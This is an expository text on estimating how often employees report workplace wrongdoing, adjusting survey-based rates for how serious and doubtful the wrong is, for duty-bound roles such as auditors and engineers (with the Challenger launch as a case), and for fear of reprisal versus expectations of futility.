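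An absurd prediction is another sign that a starting rate may be wrong for the question. If each of twenty insiders independently has a 65 percent chance of reporting a fraud, exposure is practically certain, yet frauds known to twenty people do go unreported for years. The 65 percent rate is misleading here because most of those reports went to supervisors, coworkers and friends. With the rate for reports to outside bodies, 1.8 to 6.2 percent, the chance of at least one report is between 30 and 72 percent, and with the rate for the news media it is 11 percent. Even these figures are too high to the extent that colleagues' decisions to stay silent are linked.

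When two comparison groups seem equally similar to the workplace but their rates are far apart, averaging the rates hides the difference. It is better to complete the estimate with each rate and see whether the decision would change. If a regulator would send an inspector at either rate, the choice of group doesn't matter. If the decision would change, the most useful next step is to ask the workplace's own staff, using the board's 1992 wording so that the answers can be compared.

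## Adjusting for the seriousness and proof of the wrong

A starting rate describes how observers respond to the average wrong in the comparison group. In the 2010 federal survey, that wrong was usually waste, and 69 percent of observers valued the most serious case they had seen at $5,000 or more. To predict how insiders would respond to a falsified safety certificate or a few stolen laptops, an estimator has to judge whether people report such wrongs more readily than expensive waste. That depends on how serious the wrong is and how sure an observer can be that it happened.

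### Moral intensity

Jones (1991), in *Ethical Decision Making by Individuals in Organizations*, used the term "moral intensity" for the features of a wrong that make it morally pressing. Earlier theories had explained ethical decisions mostly by the person or the workplace, and Jones argued that the issue itself matters too. He divided moral intensity into six components, and a wrong can be high on some and low on others.

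Wise, Barnett and Brown (1997), in *Consequence Seriousness, Gender, and Intentions to Blow the Whistle*, asked business students to imagine that they were a night-shift foreman at a flour mill. The mill's new process produces more dust than its equipment can handle, and managers run it only from ten at night to six in the morning, when outsiders are less likely to notice. In one version, the dust could cause serious lung disease.

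| Component | Meaning | In the mill |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | Total harm to the victims | High: serious lung disease |
| Social consensus | How far people agree that the act is wrong | Fairly high: most people would condemn hiding the dust |
| Probability of effect | Chance that the act takes place and does the harm | Uncertain: the dust "could" cause disease |
| Temporal immediacy | How soon the harm begins | Low: the disease would take years |
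| Proximity | How close the observer feels to the victims | High: they include the foreman's own crew |
| Concentration of effect | How far the harm falls on a few people instead of thinly on many | Low: it spreads over the workforce and the neighborhood |

The theory doesn't weight its components, so nobody can use it to calculate whether the mill has a higher moral intensity than a theft from a colleague's purse, where the harm is tiny but certain, immediate and close.

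According to Wise and colleagues, Jones thought that an issue must reach some threshold of intensity before people see it as a moral issue. *Putting the Pieces Back Together* describes the stages that follow, which are judging what is right, forming an intention and carrying it out. Seriousness can therefore affect both whether people recognize a wrong and whether they decide to report it. The federal reporting rates cover only people who had already recognized a wrong, so an estimator who raises such a rate because a wrong is grave should count only the effect on the decision to report.

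### Stated intentions

Wise and colleagues randomly assigned 128 students to read one of two versions of the mill story, in which the dust caused either lung disease or irritation of the throat and lungs. The students rated on a nine-point scale how likely they would be to report the problem to the appropriate agencies. The average was 6.63 for lung disease and 5.84 for irritation. Because the assignment was random, seriousness probably caused the difference. But the effect is modest, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2, and about half the gap between women (6.89) and men (5.36). The story also told the students what the dust could do, which a real foreman might not know.

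Other scenario studies have had similar results. *Determinants of Individual Tendencies in Whistleblowing* (Cahyaningtyas and Apandi, 2026) reviewed 75 studies and found that seriousness consistently predicted the intention to report. Its conclusion calls seriousness a predictor of whistleblowing behavior, but studies of intention can't support that claim.

The effect of frequent wrongdoing on reporting depends on who receives the report. *How Much You See Is How You Respond* (Kaptein, 2020) studied 3,076 employees in the United States. The more unethical behavior they saw in their organization, the less willing they were to report it internally, although this decline slowed as frequency rose. Their willingness to report externally rose steadily. The pattern depended on how supportive employees expected management to be in handling reports. People who see misconduct everywhere may conclude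 that managers tolerate it and that a regulator is a better recipient. If so, frequent wrongdoing should change the split between internal and external reports more than the total.

### Actual reports

Studies of what observers did show a less clear pattern. *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* (2004) analyzed a survey of employees at a large military base. Observers of mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified legal violations were significantly more likely to report than observers of theft, waste, safety problems or discrimination. This order does not obviously follow harm, since safety problems can kill and mismanagement often costs only money. The quality of the evidence, which also varied with the type of wrong, may explain part of the difference. Personal interest may explain another part, as the person who observes harassment is often its victim. *Type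 of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing* (2011) likewise found that the type of wrong affected how likely management accountants were to report it, and was related to how serious they thought it was.

The evidence on financial loss is somewhat more consistent. Wise and colleagues describe a 1985 study by Miceli and Near in which larger losses were associated with more reporting, particularly to outsiders. They also describe a study that found no significant link between serious consequences and whistleblowing, and another in which illegal wrongs were no more likely to be reported than less serious ones. More recently, *Public Service Motivation and Decisions to Report Wrongdoing in U.S. Federal Agencies* found that seriousness had a positive effect on reporting. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, modeled which observers in the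 2010 federal survey had reported. Adding the frequency and cost of the wrong significantly improved the model's fit. These two results appear to come from the same survey, so they are not independent confirmation.

A significant improvement in fit shows that frequency and cost matter, but not how much. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's meta-analysis found weaker correlations with actual reporting than with the intention to report, so the effect in the mill experiment is more likely to be too large than too small.

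### What employees say would matter

In 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board asked all its respondents what would be important in encouraging them to report an illegal or wasteful activity. Danger to people's lives came first, with 97 percent calling it important, followed by a serious cost to the government, at 92 percent. A serious ethical violation that cost little was important to 82 percent.

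The board also asked which concerns would affect respondents' decisions to some or a great extent. Seventy-four percent named doubt about having enough proof. Fifty-eight percent named doubt about whether the event would qualify as wrongdoing, and the same share named doubt about whether it was serious enough. Slightly fewer named the belief that nothing would be done.

These are statements people made about themselves. The 97 percent is not the share of people who report a danger they see, and it does not show how much a danger to life raises reporting. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare observers of dangerous wrongs with observers of harmless ones. The military base survey, which comes close to such a comparison, found that safety problems were among the wrongs people reported less often.

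The mismatch has several causes. Nearly nine in ten of the board's respondents had seen no wrongdoing in the past year and were imagining a case. Few people would say on a survey that human lives are unimportant to them, and an answer that almost everyone gives cannot help distinguish people who will report from people who will stay silent. The answers also depend on the options offered. In 1992 the board offered no neutral option, and 91 percent of respondents said a serious ethical violation was important even if it involved little money. In 2010 the board offered a neutral option, which 12.5 percent chose, and the share calling such a violation important fell to 82 percent.

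People may also be poor judges of what influences whether they and their colleagues report wrongdoing. In a second study, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 working Americans about 14 features of themselves and their workplaces, then how likely they would be to report unethical behavior. The participants then rated how well each feature would predict whether someone at their organization would report. They rated protection from reprisal, fear of reprisal and organizational fairness highest, but none of these predicted their own stated willingness to report. The only two features that did, concern for others and loyalty, ranked ninth and eleventh. With 150 people, the study could easily have missed modest effects, but it gives no support for assuming that the factors people rank highest have the most effect on reporting.

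### The measured effect of doubt

Doubt about a wrong is associated with real decisions not to report it. Dungan and colleagues compared 1,764 observers who had reported to someone able to act with 1,312 who had told nobody. They averaged people's ratings of their doubts about proof, seriousness and whether the event would qualify as wrongdoing into one score per person, from 1 (not at all a concern) to 4 (a great concern). Each extra point was associated with about 17 percent lower odds of reporting (the chance of reporting divided by the chance of not reporting), after adjusting for 13 other factors.

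The effect of doubt looks smaller when expressed in percentages. The 52 percent starting rate for reporting leaves out people who told only relatives, friends or coworkers. If that rate applies to someone with the average doubt score of 2.3, one more point of doubt would lower it to about 47 percent. The rate would be about 58 percent at the lowest possible score and about 44 percent at the highest.

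The same doubts had no detectable relation to what these observers said they would do about a future wrong, so someone estimating from intentions alone would have left doubt out.

The figure has two weaknesses that would bias it in opposite directions. The survey asked what doubts people would have if they saw wrongdoing tomorrow, not what doubts they had about the case they saw. An employee with photographs of a theft might still worry about proof in general, so the figure probably understates the effect of weak evidence in a particular case. But silent observers may have stressed their doubts to justify themselves, as they may have done with fear in Oelrich's survey, which would make the figure too large.

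### Harms that are uncertain, distant or legal

Suppose an engineer believes that her company's way of storing a solvent, which breaks no rule, has a one-in-twenty chance of poisoning a town's water within 15 years. The magnitude of the harm is very high, but its probability and immediacy are low, and her colleagues may not agree that anything is wrong. More evidence would settle some of her doubts, such as whether the tanks are already corroding. But it could not prove her forecast the way a doctored invoice can prove a fraud, because experts with the same data can honestly disagree about what will happen in 15 years.

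The board urged agencies to tell staff that they need only a reasonable suspicion. That advice would help someone who suspects a fraud more than it would help her, because the law covers a danger only if it is "substantial and specific". The board used the same words in its 2010 list of wrongs, so the few observers who chose that item had seen a danger they thought was already definite. The survey therefore provides no reporting rate for remote dangers.

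The mill story is the closest experimental evidence. Students were more willing to report lung disease than mild irritation, even though the disease would take years to appear, so delay alone does not seem to cancel the effect of seriousness. The experiment did not test uncertainty, because readers had no reason to doubt the hazard. Evidence on whether people report illegal wrongs more often is conflicting. The study that Wise and colleagues describe found that they did not, but people at the military base reported unspecified legal violations more than most other wrongs.

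Much of the silence about a harm like the solvent tanks probably begins before the decision to report, when insiders don't see a wrong. Suppose twenty engineers know about the tanks, and 16 of them would call a falsified inspection wrong but only six would call a lawful risk wrong. If 52 percent of those who see a wrong report it, about eight would report the falsified inspection and three would report the risk. The six may also hesitate more. *The Link Between Ethical Judgment and Action in Organizations* proposes that people rely on the opinions of groups they identify with to decide how to behave, and an engineer whose colleagues dispute her forecast cannot count on their approval.

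### The size of the adjustment

In scenario studies and most surveys, seriousness raises reporting, at least when it means financial loss. The surveys don't give a usable effect size, so the correlation of 0.2 from the mill experiment can serve as a ceiling. With a starting rate of 52 percent, that correlation would put the more serious half of cases at about 62 percent and the less serious half at about 42 percent. Going from 52 to 62 percent multiplies the odds by 1.5. The increase applies only to wrongs clearly costlier than those in the comparison group, and a third of the federal cases already involved more than $100,000.

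At the military base, waste and safety problems were both in the less-reported group, so a reporting rate derived mainly from waste is also a reasonable starting point for a danger to health or safety. The danger alone does not justify raising that rate.

| Feature of the case | Multiply the odds by | 52% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Much costlier than the usual case | 1.0 to 1.5 | 52–62% |
| Danger to health or safety instead of waste | 1.0 | 52% |
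| Doubts one point above average | 0.83 | 47% |
| Strongest possible doubts | 0.73 | 44% |
| Very serious but doubtful | 0.73 to 1.25 | 44–58% |

The last row combines the increase for seriousness with the reduction for doubt. Its range includes the starting rate, so the evidence does not support moving the estimate up or down for a grave but uncertain harm. It supports only a wider range and a separate, usually lower estimate of how many insiders would recognize the harm as wrong. Combining the multipliers also assumes that seriousness and doubt act independently, which nobody has shown. They may not, because people may demand more proof before they speak when the accusation is very grave.

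The same multipliers can be applied to rarer kinds of report, though with less confidence. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises the federal rate of reporting to outside bodies from 1.8–6.2 percent to 2.7–9 percent, so more than nine in ten observers would not report even a very costly wrong to an outside body.

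## Adjusting for people whose job is to report

The 52 percent starting rate includes both voluntary reports and role-prescribed ones, which people such as auditors, compliance officers and safety engineers make as part of their jobs. The estimate should therefore be higher than 52 percent for an insider with such a job and slightly lower for a colleague without one.

An auditor who stays silent about wrongdoing may have to explain why, whereas an ordinary employee may have to explain why she reported it. The auditor also knows whom to tell and has some power to get the wrongdoing stopped. The Psychologist, a magazine that summarized a 2012 study by Miceli, Near and colleagues, describes both felt responsibility and this kind of leverage as reasons people speak up. But leverage depends on the kind of wrongdoing, so an auditor's job is a reason to raise the estimated likelihood of reporting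 for false accounts, but not for a leaking chemical tank.

### Measuring the effect of a duty

Miceli, Near and Schwenk (1991), in *Who Blows the Whistle and Why?*, surveyed 653 directors of internal auditing who had seen what they believed was wrongdoing. The directors were less likely to report it if they did not feel compelled to by their morals or their role, if they rated their own job performance below average, or if they worked in a highly bureaucratic organization. All 653 held much the same job, so the differences between them came from how they understood their duty to report rather than whether they had one. However, they described their sense of duty after the event, and those who had stayed silent had a reason to play it down.

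Miceli and Near returned to the question in 2002 with three data sets: the 1980 federal survey, 1,046 responses to a survey by the internal auditors' professional institute, and 1,952 female federal employees who had experienced sexual harassment. *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents* (Vadera, Aguilera and Caza, 2009) says this study found that observers who saw reporting as part of their role were more likely to report and to think their report had worked. The paper lists role responsibility among the few personal factors with consistent results across studies. But its summary table gives only the effectiveness result for the 2002 study, so the study is better evidence that these observers think their reports work than that they report more often.

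A number for the effect on reporting can come from the survey of 7,663 Australian public servants behind *Whistling While They Work*. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008) divides observers into 619 who reported as part of their role, 1,497 who reported outside it and 3,125 who did not report. It also gives the share of each group who had an audit role or something similar. Those shares imply the following rates:

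| | Audit or similar role | No such role |
|---|---|---|
| Observers | About 1,320 | About 3,920 |
| Reported as part of their role | 22% | 8% |
| Reported outside their role | 29% | 28% |
| Reported either way | 51% | 37% |

People with audit-type roles had about 1.8 times the odds of reporting, but all of the difference came from reports that were part of their job.

The researchers inferred that a report was part of the job if the reporter had learned of the wrongdoing only through official duties, or was a manager reporting only on people below his or her own level. Rank also explains some of the gap. Of those who reported as part of their role, 71 percent were managers, compared with 18 percent of silent observers, and senior staff report more anyway. The figure of 1.8 is therefore probably too high an estimate of the effect of the duty itself.

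Counting every role holder who did not report as silent creates an error in the opposite direction, because it overstates their silence. Of these role holders, 52 percent said somebody else had already reported the matter, and 28 percent said they had dealt with it formally as part of their role. The figures for other observers who did not report were 19 and 4 percent.

### Auditors

Internal auditors mostly have a duty to report problems to those above them in the organization. Under their professional standards, a chief auditor who thinks managers have accepted too much risk must raise it with senior management and, if that fails, with the board. The standards also restrict auditors from giving information to outsiders unless the law or their profession requires it. If outside auditors of a company listed in the United States find a serious illegal act and the company does not correct it,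 they must report to the board, which has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the board does not, the auditors must inform the SEC themselves.

Access to the board mattered at WorldCom, an American telephone company. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, its head of internal audit, found that the company had disguised billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. Her boss, the chief financial officer, asked her to delay the audit. She went instead to the head of the board's audit committee, and within weeks the company had fired her boss and disclosed the fraud.

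Auditors also receive reports from others. *Whistle‐blowing to internal auditors* surveyed 129 chief internal auditors at American manufacturers. Within two years, 71 percent had received complaints from whistleblowers, and investigators found 65 percent of those complaints to be true. Auditors were more likely to have received complaints where the audit committee had a say in dismissing the chief auditor. The auditors' independence may have encouraged staff to come forward, or well-run companies may have had both independent auditors and staff who come forward.

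### Compliance officers

Compliance officers are supposed to make sure a company obeys the law, but they usually don't have a profession backing that duty the way auditors do. Their authority comes from the employer, and often from the executives whose conduct they have to check. Those executives may set the officers' pay and budget and decide whether they keep their jobs.

Paul Moore, the head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, was supposed to restrain the chief executive, who had the power to dismiss him. Moore said he had warned the bank's directors that it was growing too fast and that its sales culture was dangerous. The chief executive dismissed him in 2004 and gave the job to a sales manager. HBOS denied that his warnings were the reason, and its auditors, KPMG, reviewed his claims and rejected them. Four years after the dismissal, the bank came close to collapse and Lloyds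 took it over.

American sentencing guidelines are meant to reduce this dependence. A convicted company can get a lighter fine for having an effective compliance program, but in some cases only if the head of compliance reports directly to the board. Direct reporting helps, though the board may still rely on the chief executive for its view of the head of compliance.

No survey described so far gives a separate reporting rate for compliance officers, and Oelrich's finding on compliance measures concerns what other employees did. An estimator therefore has to use the figure for audit-type roles, and should take the lower part of its range when management controls the officer's job.

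### Engineers and the Challenger launch

The code of ethics of the U.S. National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put public safety first. If someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life or property, they must tell their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The code lets engineers decide which authority is appropriate and when. State boards can discipline licensed engineers, but many engineers in American manufacturing don't need a license, so they may face no penalty for breaking the code.

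The space shuttle Challenger's launch shows what a duty to warn can and cannot achieve. Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets for NASA, and rubber O-rings sealed the rockets' sections. In July 1985 one of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly, wrote to Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the evening of January 27, 1986, forecasters predicted unusual cold for the next day's launch. Thiokol's engineers expected the seals to be at about 29°F and feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. In a telephone conference with NASA, the company recommended against launching if the seals were below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

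NASA's booster managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol asked for a private discussion. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision without the engineers and approved the launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval and continued to object. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

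The engineers had seen the danger, recognized it and reported it, both within the company and to its client, so the failure came later in the chain. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the top NASA officials who decided to launch did not know that the contractor had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected. The engineers had the authority to advise but not to stop the launch, and none of them took the matter to those officials that night. Boisjoly and Lund both testified that Thiokol had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally a contractor had to prove it was safe. Thiokol had too little evidence to prove it unsafe, since few flights had taken place in cool weather.

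Some industries give staff the authority to stop work. Since 2013, for example, American regulators have required offshore oil operators to let any worker halt a job that poses an imminent danger. This makes it easier to act on a visible danger such as a gas leak. It might not have helped the Thiokol engineers, whose managers disputed that there was a danger.

Challenger is famous because the engineers' warning failed to stop the launch. When engineers object and managers postpone a launch, few outsiders hear of it, so the case is not evidence of how often such warnings work.

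### Whether a duty moves reports inward

The Australian figures suggest that a duty to report produces additional reports, mostly about people at or below the reporter's own level. They were the wrongdoers in 86 percent of reports made as part of a role, partly because the researchers' definition included managers who reported on subordinates. Only about 86 of the roughly 5,240 observers made a role report about anyone else, such as a superior or an outside contractor. A duty to report therefore probably adds far fewer reports when the wrongdoer is the role holder's own boss.

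There is little sign that a duty to report increases external reporting. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection depended on a mixture that included employees, journalists and industry regulators, rather than on the obvious watchdogs, such as auditors and the SEC. The sample excludes frauds that auditors stopped quietly, which weakens this evidence. Among the audit directors whom Miceli and colleagues surveyed, external reports were more likely when the wrongdoing harmed the public or coworkers, few others had seen it, or the organization was highly regulated. Whether people in these roles report externally seems to depend on the circumstances, except where the law names an outside recipient, as it does for outside auditors.

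### Duties that cover everyone

In most Australian police services, and in agencies that deal with child safety, every member of staff may have a legal or contractual obligation to report certain wrongs. Among all the Australians who reported, 58 percent said they believed they had a legal responsibility to do so and that it was very or extremely important to their decision. But people can cite a duty as their reason even if it didn't change what they did. American federal employees have had a general obligation to disclose waste, fraud, abuse and corruption since the early 1990s, yet in 2010, 35 percent of those who observed wrongdoing told nobody. A duty that everyone shares and managers rarely enforce is a poor reason to raise the starting rate.

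*The incentives matrix* (2010) used experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees to compare systems that relied on a legal duty to report, liability, protection or payment. In some cases, offering money led to less reporting. One explanation is that payment can weaken the sense of obligation, an effect known as crowding out. Adding the full effect of a reward to the full effect of a duty could therefore overestimate reporting. The surveys used imagined cases, so the size of either effect in practice is unknown.

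### Whether role holders are punished less

People whose job is to report are expected to do so, so their reports should look less like disloyalty. In the Australian survey, people who had reported as part of their role rated management's response to reports 3.6 out of 5, and those who had reported outside their role rated it 3.1. But the people who reported as part of their role were more senior and may have trusted management from the start. Seniority does not guarantee protection from retaliation. In *Correlates of Whistle-Blowers' Perceptions of Organizational Retaliation*, Parmerlee, Near and Jensen (1982) studied people who had filed discrimination complaints and found that organizations were more likely to retaliate against those they valued for their age, experience or education.

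People whose job is to report are also less likely to stay anonymous, because their names are usually on the report. In the 2010 federal survey, about 15 percent of everyone who told someone about wrongdoing perceived reprisal, compared with 36 percent of those who were identified. An identified auditor's risk would be below 15 percent only if identified auditors suffered reprisal less than half as often as other identified reporters, and nobody has shown that they do.

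A role may also protect people only for reports they make as part of it. Boisjoly and McDonald kept their positions after objecting to the launch, but Thiokol moved them to lesser duties after they told the presidential commission what had happened. After protests from the commission and Congress, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint, but Boisjoly went on leave and did not return. Legal protection can also be weaker for people whose job is to report. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

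### Roles that exist only on paper

NASA had safety staff in 1986, but nobody invited them to the telephone conference the night before the Challenger launch. The commission that investigated the accident found that the safety offices at two NASA centers answered to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. NASA then created a safety office that reported to its head. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators again found that the safety staff depended on the shuttle program for money and authority.

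Formal arrangements have had similarly weak results elsewhere. A newsletter from IBAC, the anti-corruption commission of the Australian state of Victoria, describes a later study of 17,778 people in 46 organizations. The researchers found little evidence that official policies alone affected what happened to people who reported wrongdoing, and concluded that a supportive culture mattered most. *Whistleblowing in financial practice* concludes that formal procedures have little effect where enforcement is weak or staff are reluctant to challenge superiors.

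An estimator can check whether a reporting role is real by asking whether its holder sees the relevant work without having to request it, and can reach someone above the managers involved without their permission. The estimator can also ask who can dismiss the holder, and whether any holder has ever delayed a project or taken a dispute to the board. A holder who cannot see the work is not an observer and should not be in the estimate. A holder who sees the work but cannot reach anyone above the managers involved without their permission should have the same estimate as any other employee. A role that exists in name only may even reduce reporting by others, if they assume that the safety office already knows.

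### The adjustment

About a quarter of observers in the Australian survey had audit-type roles. If the same was true of the federal observers, a starting rate of 52 percent and an odds ratio of 1.8 imply rates of about 62 percent for role holders and 48 percent for everyone else. Rank explains some of that gap, so the low end of the range for role holders should be close to 52 percent.

| Insider | Multiply the odds by | 52% becomes |
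|---|---|---|
| Role holder with access and independence, wrong within the role | 1.1 to 1.5 | 54–62% |
| Role holder whose own superiors are responsible | 1.0 | 52% |
| Employee without such a role, or with one only on paper | 0.87 to 1.0 | 48–52% |

These rates apply to reports to anyone able to act, most of whom are inside the organization. For reports to outside bodies, the multiplier is 1.0 for all three groups, so the federal rate of 1.8 to 6.2 percent does not change. The outside rate should be higher for people whose role legally requires them to report to a named outside body, but none of these studies measured how much higher.

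## Adjusting for what employees expect to happen

Observers who feel they ought to report still consider what would follow. Many expect that nothing will change, which researchers call futility (low perceived efficacy). Many also expect punishment. An estimator needs to distinguish these expectations because they have different remedies. A promise of confidentiality may reassure someone who is afraid of her boss, but it doesn't give someone who thinks managers never read complaints a reason to report.

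### The reasons silent observers give

In 1980 and 1983 the Merit Systems Protection Board asked federal employees who had seen wrongdoing and not reported it to give their reasons. They could mark more than one. In the 14 agencies that took part both times, they answered as follows:

| Reason for not reporting | 1980 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing would be done to correct it | 53% | 53% |
| Reporting was too great a risk | 20% | 37% |
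| Nothing could be done to correct it | 20% | 13% |
| It was not important enough | 12% | 1% |

Across all the agencies in the 1983 survey, 61 percent of silent observers thought nothing would be done and 34 percent thought the risk was too great.

The 1983 column represents only 324 people, but the rise in fear is too large to be chance. If everyone who named the risk had kept silent because of it, fear would have silenced about 14 percent of all observers in 1980 and about 26 percent in 1983. Yet the reporting rate stayed at about 30 percent. Either other reasons for silence weakened by a similar amount, or many of the people who named the risk would have kept silent anyway, or both. Almost nobody in 1983 called the matter unimportant, which suggests that observers that year had seen more serious wrongs, and a serious accusation is riskier to make.

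In 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board asked all its respondents to rate 21 concerns about an imagined case. Fifty-four percent said the belief that nothing would be done would matter to some or a great extent, and 37 percent said the same of being suspended, demoted or fired. The 1983 figures are almost identical, but only by coincidence, because those respondents were explaining why they had actually stayed silent.

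The board concluded that employees cared more about whether an agency would act than about any unpleasant consequence for themselves. The list of concerns makes that conclusion less secure, because only two items described futility while ten described some harm to the person reporting. Besides dismissal (37 percent), the harms included worse relations with coworkers (41 percent), retaliation of some unlisted kind (39 percent), a bad appraisal (36 percent) and a lost promotion (31 percent). Comparing 54 percent with 37 percent therefore compares the more common futility concern with only one of the ten harms. At least 41 percent of employees must have worried about one or more kinds of harm, and the share could easily exceed 54 percent.

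The gap in importance between fixing the problem and protection from reprisal narrows when a survey describes each with a single item. For *Whistleblower Protection* (1992), the Government Accountability Office asked 1,055 federal employees what would encourage them to report misconduct. Ninety percent said it was of great or very great importance that something be done about the problem, and 84 percent said the same of protection from reprisal. About a quarter expected their agency to retaliate if they reported, about a quarter expected it to support them, and a third had no basis for judging.

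### Silence about ordinary problems

Research on why employees keep quiet about any issue at work, not only wrongdoing, also links the two expectations. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Morrison and Milliken argued that employees in some organizations come to share the beliefs that speaking up is not worth the effort and that it is dangerous. Both beliefs can come from the same source, such as managers who dislike bad news. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). About a quarter gave futility as a reason for staying quiet, and about one person fewer gave fear of punishment. Slightly more feared being seen as a troublemaker or complainer.

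*The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) cites a survey by Leonelli of almost 4,000 employees. About half thought that outside regulators were uninterested in acting against companies or unable to, and 59 percent thought that their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously. Heese and Leonelli describe worry about retaliation as typically the most important reason for silence, the opposite of the board's ranking. The most important reason seems to depend on the question asked, who would receive the report and the workforce, so neither ranking can safely be applied to a new case.

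### Why stated reasons may understate fear

Some employees who stay silent about wrongdoing may say, and even believe, that they did so because nothing would be done, when in fact they were afraid. Blaming managers is more flattering than admitting fear. Fear can also underlie other answers. For instance, employees may worry about proof partly because a failed accusation would leave them exposed.

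Surveys also miss some frightened employees. Those who expect retaliation may not trust an employer's questionnaire, and those who have learned not to look closely at a colleague's accounts never observe any wrongdoing in them. Futility can also hide fear, because employees who are sure a report would achieve nothing have no reason to consider how afraid they would be to make one.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction. The silent observers in Oelrich's survey may have remembered more fear than they felt, because fear is a better excuse than indifference. Nobody has measured which bias is larger, but reporting rates offer a partial check. In 1983, 42 percent of observers with 30 or more years of service had reported, while no group with shorter service exceeded 31 percent. The board suggested that people who could afford to retire were less afraid. But long-serving staff also tend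 to hold higher posts, and the reporting rate was highest among people in their fifties, not those over 60, who would have been the most likely to have a pension waiting.

### Making dismissal cheaper

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied workers' fear of losing income without asking them about it, by using changes in unemployment benefits. U.S. states raise these benefits at different times and by different amounts. A large increase reduces the income workers lose if they are fired, but it doesn't change how dangerous their workplace is or how likely a safety inspector is to come. If fear of losing income keeps workers silent, complaints should rise after an increase.

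Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator about individual facilities after unemployment benefits rose. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that the extra complaints had substance. The increase in complaints came mainly from firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. If better benefits had simply made workers more assertive, complaints should have risen at well-run firms too.

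*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, an undated version of the study, estimates that a law that completely ended job losses for whistleblowers would increase complaints by 36.9 percent. It also rules out the possibility that higher benefits increased the underlying misconduct. The 36.9 percent figure is an extrapolation, because benefits replace only part of a wage for a limited time and no state removed the cost of dismissal altogether. Actual laws don't fully prevent these job losses either, and their effects are a separate question.

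If the number of hazards stays the same, 36.9 percent more complaints means that each observer is 1.37 times as likely to complain. Applying that ratio to the federal rate of reporting to outside bodies would raise the rate from 1.8–6.2 percent to about 2.5–8.5 percent. Even with their jobs completely safe, more than nine in ten observers would still not go outside, some because they feared shunning or a bad reference and others because they expected no result.

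If every silent observer who named the risk in 1983 had reported, the reporting rate would have been about 57 percent instead of 31, or 1.8 times as high, which is a larger effect than the benefits study found. The comparison is loose, because the 1983 question covered every recipient and every kind of risk, while the benefits study covered complaints to a regulator and the loss of income. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that fear silenced everyone who named it.

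According to Equitable Growth, a second study, by Dahl and Knepper, examined sexual harassment complaints after North Carolina cut the level and duration of its unemployment benefits and tightened eligibility following the recession of 2007–2009. The selectivity of complaints (roughly, the share that had merit) rose by 7 percentage points relative to nearby southern states that had not changed their benefits, as expected if people with less clear-cut cases stopped coming forward. Dahl and Knepper projected that a $1,000 cut in the maximum benefit reduces reporting of harassment by 4 percent. They inferred this drop from the kind of complaints that remained, because the missing ones could not be counted, so the estimate depends on more assumptions than a count of safety complaints does. Still, the two studies examined benefit changes in opposite directions and different kinds of wrongdoing,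 and both point to fear of lost income as a cause of silence.

### Showing that a regulator acts

No comparable experiment isolates perceived efficacy. Heese and Leonelli came closest, using a rule at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. OSHA issued a press release about a facility if its penalty exceeded a set amount, but not otherwise. This let the researchers compare an industry in a county where OSHA had publicized a violation with the same industry in another county of the same state where OSHA had found a violation but not publicized it. They used 554 press releases from 2003 to 2023 and data on more than a million tips.

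After a press release, tips about nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15 percent for six months, and then the effect disappeared. The typical industry in a county had produced 0.79 tips a month, so each release led to about 0.7 extra tips over that period. The extra tips resulted in about 14 percent more inspections, so workers who had concluded that OSHA would act on a tip were largely right.

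Perceived efficacy can explain only part of the 15 percent increase in tips. Tips rose more when the release described a case that a whistleblower had started, which fits the idea that workers had seen reporting work. But the increase came mainly from releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower program, and only tips on the same subject as the publicized violation rose significantly, so some workers had probably just learned where to complain or what counted as a violation. Releases that no news outlet covered produced no significant increase.

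The increase also came mainly from states with high union membership. Heese and Leonelli treat union membership as a sign of lower fear, since unions can defend members against retaliation. On that reading, evidence that a regulator acts increases reporting only where workers feel reasonably safe. But unions may also help members file complaints or tell them about the regulator's work, and the comparison of states cannot rule this out.

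### What makes a report effective

Insiders may be wrong about whether a report would work, but they usually have some evidence that an estimator can also examine. Near and Miceli's *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995) defines an effective report as one that ends the wrong, at least partly and within a reasonable time. It explains success mainly by power, meaning how much others in the organization need a person and how much harm ignoring them would do.

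A report's chance of success depends first on the reporter's power and credibility. A surgeon who brings in patients is harder to ignore than a temporary clerk, and managers are more likely to believe someone with relevant expertise and no obvious grudge. The power of the recipient and the wrongdoer also matters. A complaint to a compliance officer about the head of the most profitable division may fail even if the officer believes it. Anonymity can reduce the reporter's fear, but it tends to weaken the report because the recipient cannot judge the source and may be unable to ask further questions.

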